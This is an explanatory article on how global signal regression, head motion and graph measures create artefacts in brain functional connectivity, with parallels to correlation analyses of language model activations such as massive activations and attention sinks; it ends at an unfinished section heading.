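$$g(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i(t),\qquad e_i(t)=x_i(t)-\beta_i\,g(t),\qquad \beta_i=\frac{\sum_t g(t)\,x_i(t)}{\sum_t g(t)^2}$$

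Averaging $\beta_i$ over all voxels turns the $x_i(t)$ in its numerator into $g(t)$, so the average $\beta_i$ is exactly 1. The residuals therefore sum to zero at every moment:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i(t)=N g(t)-g(t)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\beta_i=0$$

The covariances of any one voxel with all voxels, itself included, therefore also sum to zero. The voxel's covariance with itself is its variance, which is positive, so its covariances with the other voxels must sum to the negative of that variance.

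If three independent signals each have variance 1, then by symmetry each $\beta_i$ is 1, and the first residual is $\tfrac{2}{3}x_1-\tfrac{1}{3}x_2-\tfrac{1}{3}x_3$. Each residual has variance 2/3 and each pair has covariance −1/3, so every correlation is −0.5. For $N$ independent signals of equal variance, the correlation is $-1/(N-1)$. With only two signals, the correlation is −1 whatever they contain, as Murphy's team confirmed in 1,000 simulations. The global signal is a collider because the researcher computes it from the same units whose correlation is being measured, and controlling for a collider can make independent units look related.

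For 360 independent regions, $-1/(N-1)$ is only about −0.003, which might suggest that the problem disappears in real data. It doesn't, because brain regions form networks. Gotts, Saad and colleagues (2013), in *The perils of global signal regression for group comparisons*, give a matrix formula that turns the covariances before regression into those after it. For voxels $i$ and $j$ it amounts to

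$$q_{ij}=p_{ij}-\frac{s_i\,s_j}{\sum_k s_k}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the covariance before regression, $q_{ij}$ the covariance after it, and $s_i$ the sum of voxel $i$'s covariances with all voxels. Suppose a brain consists of two large networks of equal size. Voxels have variance 1 and correlate at 0.5 within a network and at 0 between networks. The fraction is then about 0.25 for every pair. Variances fall to 0.75, covariances within a network to 0.25 and covariances between networks to −0.25. The correlations are now about 0.33 within networks and −0.33 between them, so two independent networks have become opposed ones. Adding a shared signal to every voxel beforehand gives exactly the same result.

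Murphy's team states its theorem for correlations rather than covariances, but the proof doesn't quite cover correlations, because the residuals may have different variances. Suppose four voxels have the residuals $u$, $u$, $u$ and $-3u$. These sum to zero, but the first voxel's correlations with the others are 1, 1 and −1, which sum to 1. Murphy and Fox later stated the result more carefully, saying that the coefficients from regressing every voxel on a chosen one average exactly zero, while the correlations do so only approximately.

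### Opposite advice in 2009

Murphy's team also tested the method on a global signal of known origin. Eight people held their breath for 20 seconds at a time, which raises the BOLD signal throughout the brain, while a flashing checkerboard activated their visual cortex. If regression removed only the effect of breathing, a map of correlations with the visual cortex should have looked the same regardless of how the two tasks were timed. But the negative regions moved when the timing changed, and none of the maps resembled the one from the checkerboard alone. The visual cortex stayed positively correlated whatever the timing, so the positive results were more trustworthy than the negative ones.

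Murphy's team then scanned 12 people at rest and correlated every voxel with a region in the default mode network. Before regression, no more than 0.6% of any person's voxels had a correlation below −0.35, but afterwards about 5% did, on average. Before regression, those same voxels had average correlations that ranged from −0.24 in one person to 0.49 in another. These averages are more informative than the voxels' mean after regression, −0.42, because the team had selected the voxels for being below −0.35 after regression. Correcting for each person's recorded breathing, rather than for the global signal, left the correlations almost unchanged. The team concluded that regression was the most likely cause of the opposed networks, and advised against using it.

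In *The Global Signal and Observed Anticorrelated Resting State Brain Networks*, published the same year, Fox and colleagues accepted the algebra but recommended regression. They found that it made individual networks easier to detect and brought the correlations closer to known anatomy. They also argued that regression couldn't explain several features of the opposed networks, including where the negative correlations lie, how consistent they are from person to person, and why some exist before regression.

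The first two features are weaker evidence than they seem. The full table of covariances before regression determines where the negative values go, which the zero sum alone does not. People's brains have broadly similar networks, so regression will put negative values in similar places in most people, as it would if everyone in a group had the two independent networks from the example above. Murphy and Fox acknowledge that a consistent shift can show up as a significant anti-correlation in a group.

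Negative correlations that appear without regression are harder to dismiss as artifacts. Murphy and Fox list studies that found them after other kinds of noise correction, or after people had taken caffeine. In awake rats, a region of the frontal cortex and the amygdala were anti-correlated with and without regression, but under anaesthesia they weren't anti-correlated even with regression. Recordings from electrodes placed on the human brain have also confirmed some negative correlations, although regression produced others that the recordings didn't show. So some negative correlations between brain regions are probably real, but finding one after regression isn't enough to show that it is.

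### The joint statement

By 2017 Kevin Murphy and Michael Fox had written a consensus paper together. They agreed that regression necessarily produces negative values, that these may be artefacts, and that it is hard to tell which ones are without a gold standard. They also agreed that no processing method shows the brain's "true" organisation, and that the best choice is the one that predicts what a researcher wants to know. They compared the brain to a pond on a windy day. Finding the wind's direction requires the movement of the whole surface, but subtracting that movement may help to find where a pebble fell in.

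The case for regression rests on several practical successes. It removes some of the effect of head movement, breathing and heartbeat, even when nobody recorded them, and sharpens the borders of networks. Correlations computed after regression correctly predict which regions will become relatively more or less active in a task, and regression has helped to predict patients' symptoms from the location of a brain injury. Its effect on reliability is less clear. For measures computed from graphs, some studies found that repeated scans agreed more after regression, others found that they agreed less, and others found no difference. Murphy and Fox also point out that other corrections usually give results similar to those of regression, and that the outliers tend to be analyses with no correction for the global signal.

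Predictive success is a good standard for choosing a method to predict symptoms, but it is less helpful for deciding whether two networks oppose each other. Global signal regression can predict relative changes correctly because it measures each region against the average, but a region can rise less than average without falling.

### Group comparisons and a model of the mouse cortex

Global signal regression is especially problematic when researchers compare groups of people. Gotts and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier simulation of two groups, each with three patches of voxels. The only difference between the groups was that patches 1 and 2 were correlated in the second group but not the first. After regression, the groups' correlations differed significantly everywhere, even within patches.

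They then looked for the same effect in resting scans of 31 people with autism and 29 without, aged 12 to 23. With 1,880 regions there were nearly 1.8 million pairs to compare. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which one group had a significantly stronger correlation.

| Correction | Stronger without autism | Stronger with autism |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (movement, ventricles, local white matter) | 1.9% | 1.6% |
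| Basic, plus recorded breathing and heartbeat | 5.7% | 1.0% |
| Basic, plus global signal regression | 3.2% | 3.8% |

Gotts's team prefers the second method, under which people without autism have the stronger correlation in more than five out of six significant pairs. Regression reverses the balance. The reversal is limited evidence, because nobody knows the true difference between the groups and the threshold was 0.05 without correction for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would make about 2.5% of pairs significant in each direction. But the team could explain the change, since the formula used the data before regression to predict about 95% of the variation in the correlations after it. Regression also changed the ranking of the pairs, which a uniform downward shift would not do. The rank correlation between the tables before and after regression was only about 0.7, compared with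 more than 0.98 between the tables from the other methods.

The team suggests that researchers without recordings of breathing and heartbeat compute each person's average correlation over the whole brain and control for it when comparing the groups. This method leaves the time series unchanged. It gave 6.1% and 1.9%, close to the result with the physiological recordings.

Modelling supports the idea that anti-correlations can originate in the cortex. In *Attractor dynamics of a whole-cortex network model*, Fasoli, Coletta and colleagues (2026) simulated 34 regions of the mouse cortex, connected according to a map of its nerve fibres. They adjusted six parameters to match the average signals and ordinary correlations in real mouse scans. After global signal regression, both the model and the scans had negative correlations between the default mode network and a network of sensory and motor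 regions, and their tables of correlations matched at 0.57.

Fasoli's team regards this as more than a by-product of the fit, because they never fitted the model to data after regression. The formula gives some reason for doubt, since covariances after regression depend only on those before it, and the team had fitted the model to something close to the latter. However, the model doesn't include breathing, heartbeat or head movement, so it shows that connections within the cortex could be enough to produce both the mostly positive correlations and the opposed pattern that regression uncovers.

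### Mean subtraction inside language models

Some language models perform a similar subtraction as part of their normal operation. Before each attention or feed-forward block, a transformer usually normalises the residual stream so that the block receives numbers of a manageable size. Older models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, use layer normalisation. If $h_i$ is the value of hidden dimension $i$ at some token, $\bar h$ the average of all dimensions at that token and $s$ their standard deviation, the block receives

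$$\gamma_i z_i+b_i,\qquad z_i=\frac{h_i-\bar h}{s}$$

where the gain $\gamma_i$ and the bias $b_i$ are learned. The $z_i$ sum to zero at every token, like the residuals after global signal regression, so the covariances of each $z_i$ with all the others and itself sum to zero too. The gain and bias break this rule for the covariances of the outputs. They don't affect the size of any correlation, though, because correlations ignore scale and offset, and they reverse its sign only if one of the two gains is negative.

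In a model with 768 hidden dimensions, subtracting the mean from independent values would produce correlations of only about −0.001. As in the brain, the effect can be much larger if the dimensions form groups. The subtraction changes only the input to a block, not the residual stream itself.

Layer normalisation also settles whether removing the average signal discards anything that matters, a question that has no answer in neuroscience. If every block and the final readout subtract $\bar h$ first, adding the same number to all hidden dimensions at a token can't change the model's output. A researcher can therefore subtract the average of the residual stream from the recordings without losing anything the model uses. The subtraction may still create negative correlations that researchers could misread.

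Most newer models use root-mean-square normalisation, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write for $d$ dimensions as

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)=\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

RMSNorm divides every dimension of a token's residual stream vector by the vector's root mean square, so one enormous value shrinks all the others. It doesn't subtract the mean, so the values needn't sum to zero and their average can affect the output.

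### Massive activations as a shared signal

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found such enormous values in many models and named them massive activations. In a short text, LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, had at most four among roughly 40,000 values in a middle layer. The largest was about 2,600, compared with a median size of 0.2. All were in the same two hidden dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) note in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that massive activations in Google's Gemma 3 can exceed 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format.

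A single token like this can determine a correlation. Suppose two hidden dimensions are independent with variance 1 over a text of $T$ tokens, except that both reach the value $a$ at the first token. Their correlation is then roughly

$$r\approx\frac{a^2}{a^2+T}$$

For $a=100$ and $T=256$ this is about 0.975, and with 1,024 tokens it is still 0.91. The two values in LLaMA2-7B average 2,557 and −1,507 at their largest, so if the rest of the text is unremarkable, the two dimensions should correlate at almost exactly −1. This would be a strong link in a correlation graph, even though it comes from one or two tokens.

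Massive activations dominate other statistics as well. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a lower bound on how much of a layer's activity lies along a single direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The share of the total along the main direction is at least

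$$\frac{M/R+\alpha}{M/R+1}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors line up with the first. If the first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 1,023 others, the share is at least 99.9%, even when $\alpha$ is zero. The team explains in this way why the middle layers of many models appear to compress their representations. In LLaMA3-8B, they stopped the first feed-forward block from adding to the first token, and the apparent compression disappeared. But the bound is arithmetic, like the negative values after global signal regression. One very long vector is enough to satisfy it, whatever happens to the representations of the other tokens.

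### Cleaning the recordings

*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) considers three ways to stop a few dominant dimensions from distorting comparisons between word representations: standardising each dimension, removing the strongest shared components, and comparing ranks instead of values. These don't work equally well for correlations between dimensions. The next table shows the results of applying them, and two other treatments, to the pair of independent dimensions above. It assumes a text of 256 tokens represented in 768 dimensions, of which only these two have a spike.

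| Treatment | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.975 |
| Standardise each dimension | 0.975 |
| Global signal regression | 0.970 |
| Remove the strongest component | −0.93 |
| Correlate ranks instead of values | 0.01 |
| Leave out the first token | 0 |

Standardising changes nothing because the Pearson correlation already standardises. Global signal regression barely helps because the spike occurs in only two of 768 dimensions and so contributes little to the average across all of them. Massive activations differ in this way from the brain's global signal, which is present in nearly every voxel.

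Removing the strongest component causes the same problem that Murphy's team found. If $v_i$ is the weight of dimension $i$ in that component, the residuals satisfy $\sum_i v_i e_i(t)=0$ at every token. This is a weighted version of the zero sum, and here almost all the weight falls on two dimensions, so their residuals are nearly mirror images. A researcher could easily mistake this for a discovery of two opposed units.

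Leaving out the tokens with massive activations avoids this, if the researcher knows which they are. In some models, leaving out the first token is enough, but in others massive activations also appear at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

### Artefact or function

Researchers also disagree about whether massive activations do anything useful. Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this by changing the four values in LLaMA2-7B. Setting them to zero made the model's predictions collapse, and its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their averages over many texts didn't change accuracy. So the values must be large but needn't vary with the text. Correlations suggest the opposite, because a value that is nearly the same in every text still accounts for most of the variation between tokens within each one.

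The large values help to produce attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the attention of later tokens regardless of their meaning. When a block has nothing useful to fetch from the text, it can attend to such a token and add almost nothing. The origin of the large values is also fairly clear. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention blocks treat it the same way in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this steers the token towards a direction that one or two early blocks amplify enormously. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the trigger to a single dimension of the amplifying block's input. Near the end of the network, other blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of the opposite sign, which is a real case of later layers erasing what earlier ones wrote.

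Sun, Canziani and colleagues think massive activations are a by-product of how designers arrange normalisation. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with different designs and compared the results. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Design | Largest activation | Attention sinks | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
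| A bounded function instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| Learned gates on attention outputs | 202 | 4.5% | 10.0 |

Every alternative greatly reduced the massive activations without making predictions worse, and two of them kept the attention sinks.

Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, argues that massive activations serve a function. He split the residual stream of small models into one part for intermediate work and another from which the output is read. If massive activations arose only because one stream had to do both jobs, they should have been absent from the second part. The models still developed a dominant dimension there, strongest at the first token. However, it was smaller than in a standard model, and a comparison model that suppressed such dimensions with a different normalisation predicted text equally well. Vemula's standard model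 of 290 million parameters is also an odd stand-in for larger ones, because its dominant dimension was no stronger at the first token than elsewhere.

These results are compatible if we separate what a trained model depends on from what any model needs. A model trained with the standard design comes to depend on its massive activations, so removing them afterwards destroys its performance. A model trained with another design can do the same job by other means. Neuroscientists can't make this distinction for the global signal, because they can't raise a brain with a different blood supply or hold its arousal at an average level while everything else continues.

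Researchers can clean the recordings without changing the model. Leaving the first token out of a correlation, for example, doesn't test whether the model needs that token. The remaining data may still contain a shared signal, because later tokens differ in how much attention they give to the first token, the attention sink. A token that gives the sink more attention takes less from the rest of the text, which would weaken many hidden dimensions at once. Like arousal in the brain, this variation would influence many units and also be part of how the system works.

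## Reanalyses of brain scans: head motion and misidentified hubs

Researchers knew by 1996 that head movement can distort fMRI measurements of activity during tasks, but they didn't examine its effect on functional connectivity for another 16 years (Ciric, Wolf and colleagues, 2016, *Benchmarking confound regression strategies for the control of motion artifact*). They asked people to lie still and used software to realign the images afterwards. In early 2012, three teams reported that movements of a fraction of a millimetre systematically change the correlations. A dispute about hubs followed a year later. More of that dispute applies to other systems, because it concerned the mathematics of correlation graphs rather than the scanner.

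### Why movement affects near and distant regions differently

A moving head changes the signal in most of the brain at once, usually lowering it. It also blurs the image, mixing the signals of neighbouring voxels. Suppose the signals in two regions have variance 1 and a true correlation of 0.5, and in 5 of 120 images a movement adds a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 3 to each signal. This adds $9 \times 5/120 = 0.375$ to each variance. If both regions receive the same disturbance, as neighbours might, their covariance grows by the same amount and their correlation rises to $0.875/1.375 \approx 0.64$. If they receive unrelated disturbances, as distant regions might, their correlation falls to $0.5/1.375 \approx 0.36$. Movement in about 4% of the images can therefore make nearby regions look more connected and distant regions less connected.

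Power, Barnes and colleagues found this pattern in three groups of children, adolescents and adults without diagnoses. In *Spurious but systematic correlations in functional connectivity MRI networks* (2012), they reported that movement raised many short-distance correlations and lowered many long-distance ones, even after they had realigned the images and regressed out the estimated movement. They proposed two measures for finding bad images. Framewise displacement adds up the changes in the head's position and angle since the previous image. The other measures how much the signal has changed across the brain. Researchers can then delete the images that score badly, which is now called scrubbing or censoring.

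Van Dijk, Sabuncu and Buckner (2012), in *The influence of head motion on intrinsic functional connectivity MRI*, measured the effect in 1,000 healthy adults aged 18 to 30, each with two resting scans of 124 images. They sorted them into ten groups of 100 by their average head movement between images. The stillest group averaged 0.027 mm and the most restless 0.100 mm, both far less than the 3 mm width of a voxel. People who moved more had weaker correlations within the default mode network (r = −0.18) and within a network of frontal and parietal regions (−0.16). They had slightly stronger correlations between the left and right motor areas (0.07) and between neighbouring voxels (0.09).

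A correlation of −0.18 means that movement accounts for only about 3% of the variance between people in the strength of the default mode network, but it can still dominate a comparison of groups. Given this correlation, the stillest and most restless groups should differ in that strength by about 0.6 standard deviations.

Van Dijk's team also compared two groups whose average movement differed by only 0.004 mm. The map of differences looked like the default mode network, and the team concluded that movement was most likely the entire cause. The evidence for this is weak. Going by the overall trend, so small a gap in movement should produce a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations, whereas two random groups of 100 people typically differ by about 0.14 by chance. A chance difference could also look like the default mode network, because the strength of that network varies between people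 for many reasons. The contrast between the extreme groups is better evidence, although they also differed in sex (67% women in the group that moved least and 45% in the group that moved most).

The opposite signs for near and distant regions may partly come from global signal regression, which Van Dijk's team used. It forces the average correlation to about zero, so if movement raises correlations between near regions more than between distant ones, the distant ones can appear to fall. A psychiatric dataset, *The Transdiagnostic Connectome Project*, fits this explanation. Before noise removal, people who moved more had stronger correlations across most of the brain, and the relationship between movement and connection strength averaged 0.12 to 0.16. After removal of noise components and the global signal, it averaged 0.00 to 0.02, and some scans showed negative relationships.

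### Development, ageing and autism

Children move more than adults, so movement alone can make a child's brain look locally connected and an adult's look connected over long distances. This pattern almost exactly matches how researchers believed the brain developed. In 2009 Damien Fair and colleagues, including Power, had concluded that functional networks develop from a "local to distributed" organisation. Monti (2019) presents that result alongside the findings on movement in a lecture. Many of the people in the 2012 scans had taken part in earlier studies of development by the same laboratory. When Power's team deleted the images with movement, they had to modify their previous conclusions.

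Satterthwaite (2012), in *Impact of in-scanner head motion on multiple measures of functional connectivity*, tested how much of the developmental effect remained after controlling for head motion. Among the 456 children and adolescents in the sample, age was closely related to movement. Excluding the 35 who moved most didn't remove that relationship, so the team selected 348 participants in whom age and movement were unrelated. Older participants still had stronger connectivity between two parts of the default mode network, the posterior cingulate and the medial prefrontal cortex, but the effect was considerably weaker than before the matching. Development does seem to change these correlations, but by less than it appeared to in the uncorrected scans. Movement also lowered modularity, a measure of how sharply a graph divides into communities.

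Van Dijk's team rechecked a 2007 study of ageing from their own laboratory, which had found weaker connectivity in older adults. The older group had moved more, and controlling for movement reduced the correlation between age and connectivity from 0.71 to 0.54, so most of the effect remained. The original researchers had tried to rule out movement by checking that correlations within the visual system were the same in both groups. They assumed that movement would weaken correlations everywhere, but it can strengthen local ones, so the check was inadequate.

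Research on autism provides a clearer case of a mistaken conclusion. According to *Motion impact score for detecting spurious brain-behavior associations* (Kay, Montez and colleagues, 2025), some researchers had reported that autism weakens long-distance connectivity when their autistic participants had simply moved more during the scans. Autism could still weaken long-distance connectivity, but those scans don't establish it.

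### How well the corrections work

Ciric and colleagues compared 12 ways of removing the effect of movement, using six-minute scans of 193 young adults. They had already excluded anyone who moved a lot, so the remaining movements were very small. For each connection in the brain, they checked whether its strength still correlated with how much people had moved. The table shows how many connections still had this correlation under some of the methods.

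| Correction | Connections still related to movement |
|---|---|
| Six estimates of head position and angle | 82% |
| 24 terms calculated from those estimates | 79% |
| Average signals of white matter and ventricles | 33% |
| Removal of independent components that resemble movement | 12% |
| Head position, white matter, ventricles and global signal | 4% |
| 36 terms, including the global signal, plus removal of bad images | under 1% |

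Regressing out the head's position, the obvious remedy, worked worst. The methods that remove a signal shared by the whole brain did much better, probably because movement lowers the signal nearly everywhere at once. But they leave more of the effect of movement in short connections than in long-distance ones. Deleting bad images reduces this difference but leaves less data. Even if all 120 images were independent, the 36 terms alone would use up nearly a third of the information in them.

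A method could get a result under 1% by removing brain activity along with the movement, so a low result doesn't mean that the corrected scans are accurate. Ciric and colleagues also cite evidence that people who usually move a lot have unusual connectivity even in scans where they lie still, so some of what the corrections remove may be a real difference between people.

Kay and colleagues asked whether movement still distorts particular findings. They related the functional connectivity of 7,270 children aged 9 and 10 to 45 traits, including height, family income and test scores. Movement explained 73% of the variation in the signal between children before the main corrections and 23% afterwards. The strongest correlation between movement and any single connection was 0.10, compared with 0.06 for family income, which had the largest effect of the 45 traits.

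To separate the effects of movement from those of traits, the researchers split each child's scan into a half with more movement and a half with less, then subtracted one half's connectivity from the other's. A child's height is the same in both halves, so any real relationship between height and connectivity should cancel. If height still predicts the difference, movement is distorting the result. The researchers also ran the test with random identification numbers in place of a trait and never found a significant result.

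Movement significantly exaggerated the findings for 19 of the 45 traits. After the team deleted every image with more than 0.2 mm of movement, movement exaggerated the findings for only one trait, no more than expected by chance at their significance threshold, but it still weakened or hid the findings for 17 traits, as many as before. A stricter limit of 0.1 mm reduced that number to 9 but excluded 2,712 children and turned a sample with slightly more boys into one with slightly more girls. Smaller studies can't easily run the test, because even with 5,000 children it detected the known effect of movement on one of the reasoning scores only 55% of the time.

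A trait's correlation with movement didn't predict whether movement had exaggerated its findings. Researchers therefore can't rule out exaggeration just by showing that the groups moved about equally. The number of traits with exaggerated findings also depended on the amount of data. It fell from 19 to 9 when the team used eight minutes of data from every child, without deleting any images for movement.

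### When two sets of text differ

Comparisons of a language model's activity on different sets of text can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a researcher compares a model's functional connectivity on true and false statements, and the false ones are longer. Length then confounds the comparison, as head motion confounded comparisons of children and adults.

Text length changes correlations in at least two ways. If two otherwise independent hidden dimensions both reach 20 at the first token and have variance 1 elsewhere, they correlate at about 0.61 over 256 tokens and 0.28 over 1,024. Short texts also give noisier estimates. If tokens are independent, the measured correlation between two independent dimensions has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ tokens. In a layer with 768 such dimensions, counting every correlation above 0.1 or below −0.1 as a link would produce about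 32,000 false links from 256 tokens and about 400 from 1,024. A researcher might conclude that the model is more densely connected on shorter texts.

A token's position in the text can do the same. Suppose two dimensions each equal $p$ plus independent noise of variance 1, where $p$ rises evenly from −1 at the start of a text to 1 at the end. They correlate at 0.25 over the whole text but only 0.08 over its second half. Repetition reduces the effective amount of data, because a model tends to produce similar activations when it processes the same passage again. A 1,024-token text that consists of the same 256-token passage four times may give correlations nearly as noisy as those from 256 tokens.

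With topic, the mixture matters. Suppose two units are independent within code and within prose, with variance 1, but both average 1 on code and −1 on prose. If a share $q$ of the tokens is code, their correlation over the whole set is

$$r = \frac{4q(1-q)}{1+4q(1-q)}$$

This is 0.50 when half the tokens are code and 0.26 when a tenth are, although the model processes each token the same way in both sets.

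For a matched comparison, the two sets of texts need the same distribution of lengths, not just the same average. A set with equal numbers of 128-token and 1,920-token texts has the same average length as a set of 1,024-token texts, but in the example with the first token, the average correlation would be 0.47 in the mixed set and 0.28 in the other. The sets also need the same combinations of length with topic and the other properties. Otherwise, the long texts could be mostly code in one set and prose in the other.

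The simplest way to do this is to use pairs of texts. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" share their length, topic and most of their words. The researcher can use the same token positions from both, leave out the first token, and compute each correlation from the same amount of text. Every pair may still differ in some other way. For example, false statements are usually more surprising, so a matched comparison also needs surprising truths and unsurprising falsehoods. The researcher has to guess what else affects the model in order to match it, just as brain-imaging researchers had to think of movement before they could control for it.

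A researcher can also swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs and repeat the analysis to see how large a difference chance produces. Comparing two sets of true statements that differ only in length shows how much of a difference length makes. But the researcher shouldn't match the sets on something that the property under study affects, such as the model's answer, because keeping only the cases with the same answer would control for a collider or remove part of the effect.

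Matching is easier in a language model than in a scanner. Excluding restless children shrinks a sample and changes who is in it, whereas a researcher studying a language model can write more sentences. The researcher can also vary the nuisance variable on its own, for example by putting neutral text of different lengths before the same statement. But some properties are hard to separate. Requests that a model refuses are mostly about dangerous topics, so matching refused and accepted requests by topic could remove part of what the model responds to.

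### Degree and the size of communities

Movement and global signal regression can also distort a node's degree, the number of links it has, which researchers had often used to find the brain's hubs. In *Cortical hubs revealed by intrinsic functional connectivity* (2009), Buckner, Sepulcre and colleagues mapped degree across the cortex in two sets of scans, each with 24 people. Their hubs included the posterior cingulate and parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex. They suggested that such areas connect specialised systems, and might also contribute to metabolic processes involved in disease. Finding the hubs in both datasets is good evidence that the map is repeatable, but it doesn't show that high degree identifies the areas that connect systems.

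In 2013 Jonathan Power and colleagues argued that a high degree often doesn't identify a hub in a correlation graph, because a node's degree largely reflects the size of its community. An airport adds its routes one by one, but a brain region that shares one fluctuating signal with 39 others correlates with all 39 at once.

An example graph has a community of 40 nodes, a community of 5, and one connecting node. Within each community, every node links to every other, and the connector has two links to each community. If the connector counts as a member of the small community, the values are as follows.

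| Nodes | Degree | Participation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Large community, 38 nodes | 39 | 0 |
| Large community, 2 nodes linked to the connector | 40 | 0.05 |
| Small community, 3 nodes | 4 | 0 |
| Small community, 2 nodes linked to the connector | 5 | 0 |
| Connector | 4 | 0.5 |

Half the connector's links go to each community, so its participation coefficient is $1 - (1/2)^2 - (1/2)^2 = 0.5$. It is the only node whose removal would split the graph in two, yet no node has a lower degree. A researcher who looked for hubs by degree would choose the 40 members of the large community, even though removing any one of them would leave the graph connected.

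The number of nodes also depends on how finely researchers divide the brain. If each voxel is a node, a large region contains many nodes that correlate with one another. Liu and Tian (2014), in *A Data-Driven Method to Reduce the Impact of Region Size*, corrected for this by ignoring links within a region and adjusting links to other regions for those regions' size. They concluded that the usual count of links had overestimated nodes' degree.

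The high-degree regions may still be important. The default mode network, for example, might be large because it does a lot. But a region's degree doesn't show whether it holds the network together or merely takes part in it.

### Degree as correlation with the average

Researchers often add up a node's correlations instead of counting those above a threshold. If they keep the signs, this sum measures something very simple. Let $z_i(t)$ be the signal of unit $i$ after standardising it to mean 0 and variance 1, and let $G$ be the average of all $N$ standardised signals. Correlations are then averages of products, so

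$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_{ij} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} z_i(t)\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j(t) = N\,\text{cov}(z_i, G) = N\sigma_G\,\text{corr}(z_i, G)$$

where $\sigma_G$ is the standard deviation of $G$. The sum includes the unit's correlation with itself, which adds 1 for every unit and doesn't affect their order. $N\sigma_G$ is also the same for every unit. Ranking units by the signed sum of their correlations is therefore the same as ranking them by how well they follow the average signal.

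In a set of 45 units, 40 might correlate with one another at 0.5, and the other 5 might correlate with one another at 0.5 but not with the 40. Each unit's correlations, including its correlation of 1 with itself, then sum to 20.5 in the large group and 3 in the small one. Units in the large group correlate with the average of all 45 at 0.71 and those in the small group at 0.10, because the large group makes up most of the average. Breathing and head movement can also raise a unit's sum, and they enter the average too.

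The identity isn't exact when researchers apply a threshold or take absolute values. Even then, the units that follow a strong shared signal most closely will usually have high degree. Global signal regression makes each unit's covariances sum to zero, so any hubs researchers find afterwards must come from how they select or weight the remaining correlations.

### Triangles that correlation creates

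Clustering measures how often a node's neighbours also link to each other. If node $i$ has $k_i$ neighbours and $t_i$ links run between them, its clustering coefficient is

$$C_i = \frac{2t_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}$$

which is 1 when every pair of neighbours has a link. Brain graphs tend to score much higher than random graphs while also having short paths between nodes, a combination that researchers call small-world organisation.

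Measuring connections by correlation creates some of this clustering. Suppose A drives B and C, which aren't connected to each other, and A correlates with each at 0.8. With no other source of shared activity, B and C correlate at $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. A threshold of 0.5 then links all three in a triangle, although only two of those connections exist.

For high correlations the triangle is unavoidable. A partial correlation can't lie below −1, and rearranging its formula gives

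$$r_{BC} \geq r_{AB}\,r_{AC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{AC}^2)}$$

If A correlates with both B and C at 0.9, then B and C must correlate at 0.62 or more, regardless of what connects them. If A's correlations with B and C are both 0.5, the lower limit is −0.5, so B and C need not correlate positively, but the middle of the possible range is 0.25 rather than zero.

The usual random graphs don't reflect this. Researchers make them by randomly swapping the ends of the real graph's links while keeping each node's degree. The swaps break up triangles that correlation would have created even between randomly connected units. Andrew Zalesky and colleagues therefore argued in *On the use of correlation as a measure of network connectivity* (2012) for comparison graphs that preserve the structure correlation creates. A researcher could build one by generating artificial signals and correlating them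 in the same way as the real ones. With their own comparison graphs, Zalesky's team found weaker evidence of small-world organisation. They also found that graphs of partial correlations are inherently less clustered than random ones, so researchers can't directly compare clustering between the two kinds of graph.

### Evidence that connectors matter

If the participation coefficient identifies regions that connect communities, damage to those regions should impair many abilities. In 2014 David Warren, Power and colleagues tested this in 30 patients with lasting brain damage. In 19 patients the damage affected regions chosen for high participation and for having several communities nearby, and in the other 11 it affected regions chosen for high degree. The first group had severe problems across many areas of thinking, and the second had narrower ones. Power (2014), in *Defining and Describing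 the Functional Network Organization of the Healthy Human Brain*, describes the result as confirming predictions made from scans of healthy people.

Gordon (2018) cites further support from work in which damage to hubs, or magnetic stimulation of them, altered the function of brain networks. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because something changed the brain from outside. But strokes and tumours don't occur at random, and they can cut nerve fibres that pass beneath a region to other regions. Damage where many fibres meet could therefore cause widespread problems whatever the nearby cortex does. With 19 and 11 patients, it is also hard to rule out the effects of differences in the size and position of the damage.

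Bertolero, Yeo and D’Esposito (2015), in *The modular and integrative functional architecture of the human brain*, studied how connectors function in healthy people. They built graphs from the resting scans of 24 people, mainly using the strongest 15% of correlations, and combined them with a database of 9,208 experiments on 77 tasks. Activity in nodes with high participation was more likely in tasks that required more cognitive functions. Nodes with links mostly inside one community showed no such increase, even if they had many of those links. The result held across several ways of dividing the brain into nodes.

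Bertolero's team suggests that connectors help communities to interact while each keeps its own function, but connectors could also be nodes that mix signals from neighbouring communities. The team found that connectors lie where many different functions produce activity, and cites earlier work placing such regions where several communities are physically close. A node on a border can contain voxels from both sides. If it records $x = (u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, where $u$ and $v$ are independent signals with variance 1 from two communities, it correlates with each at 0.71 and gets a high participation coefficient. It will also be active whenever either community is, without passing anything between them. The lesion results are evidence against mixing as a full explanation, since damage to a node that only mixes its neighbours' signals need not cause such wide problems, but mixing probably explains some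 connectors.

### Hub artefacts outside the brain

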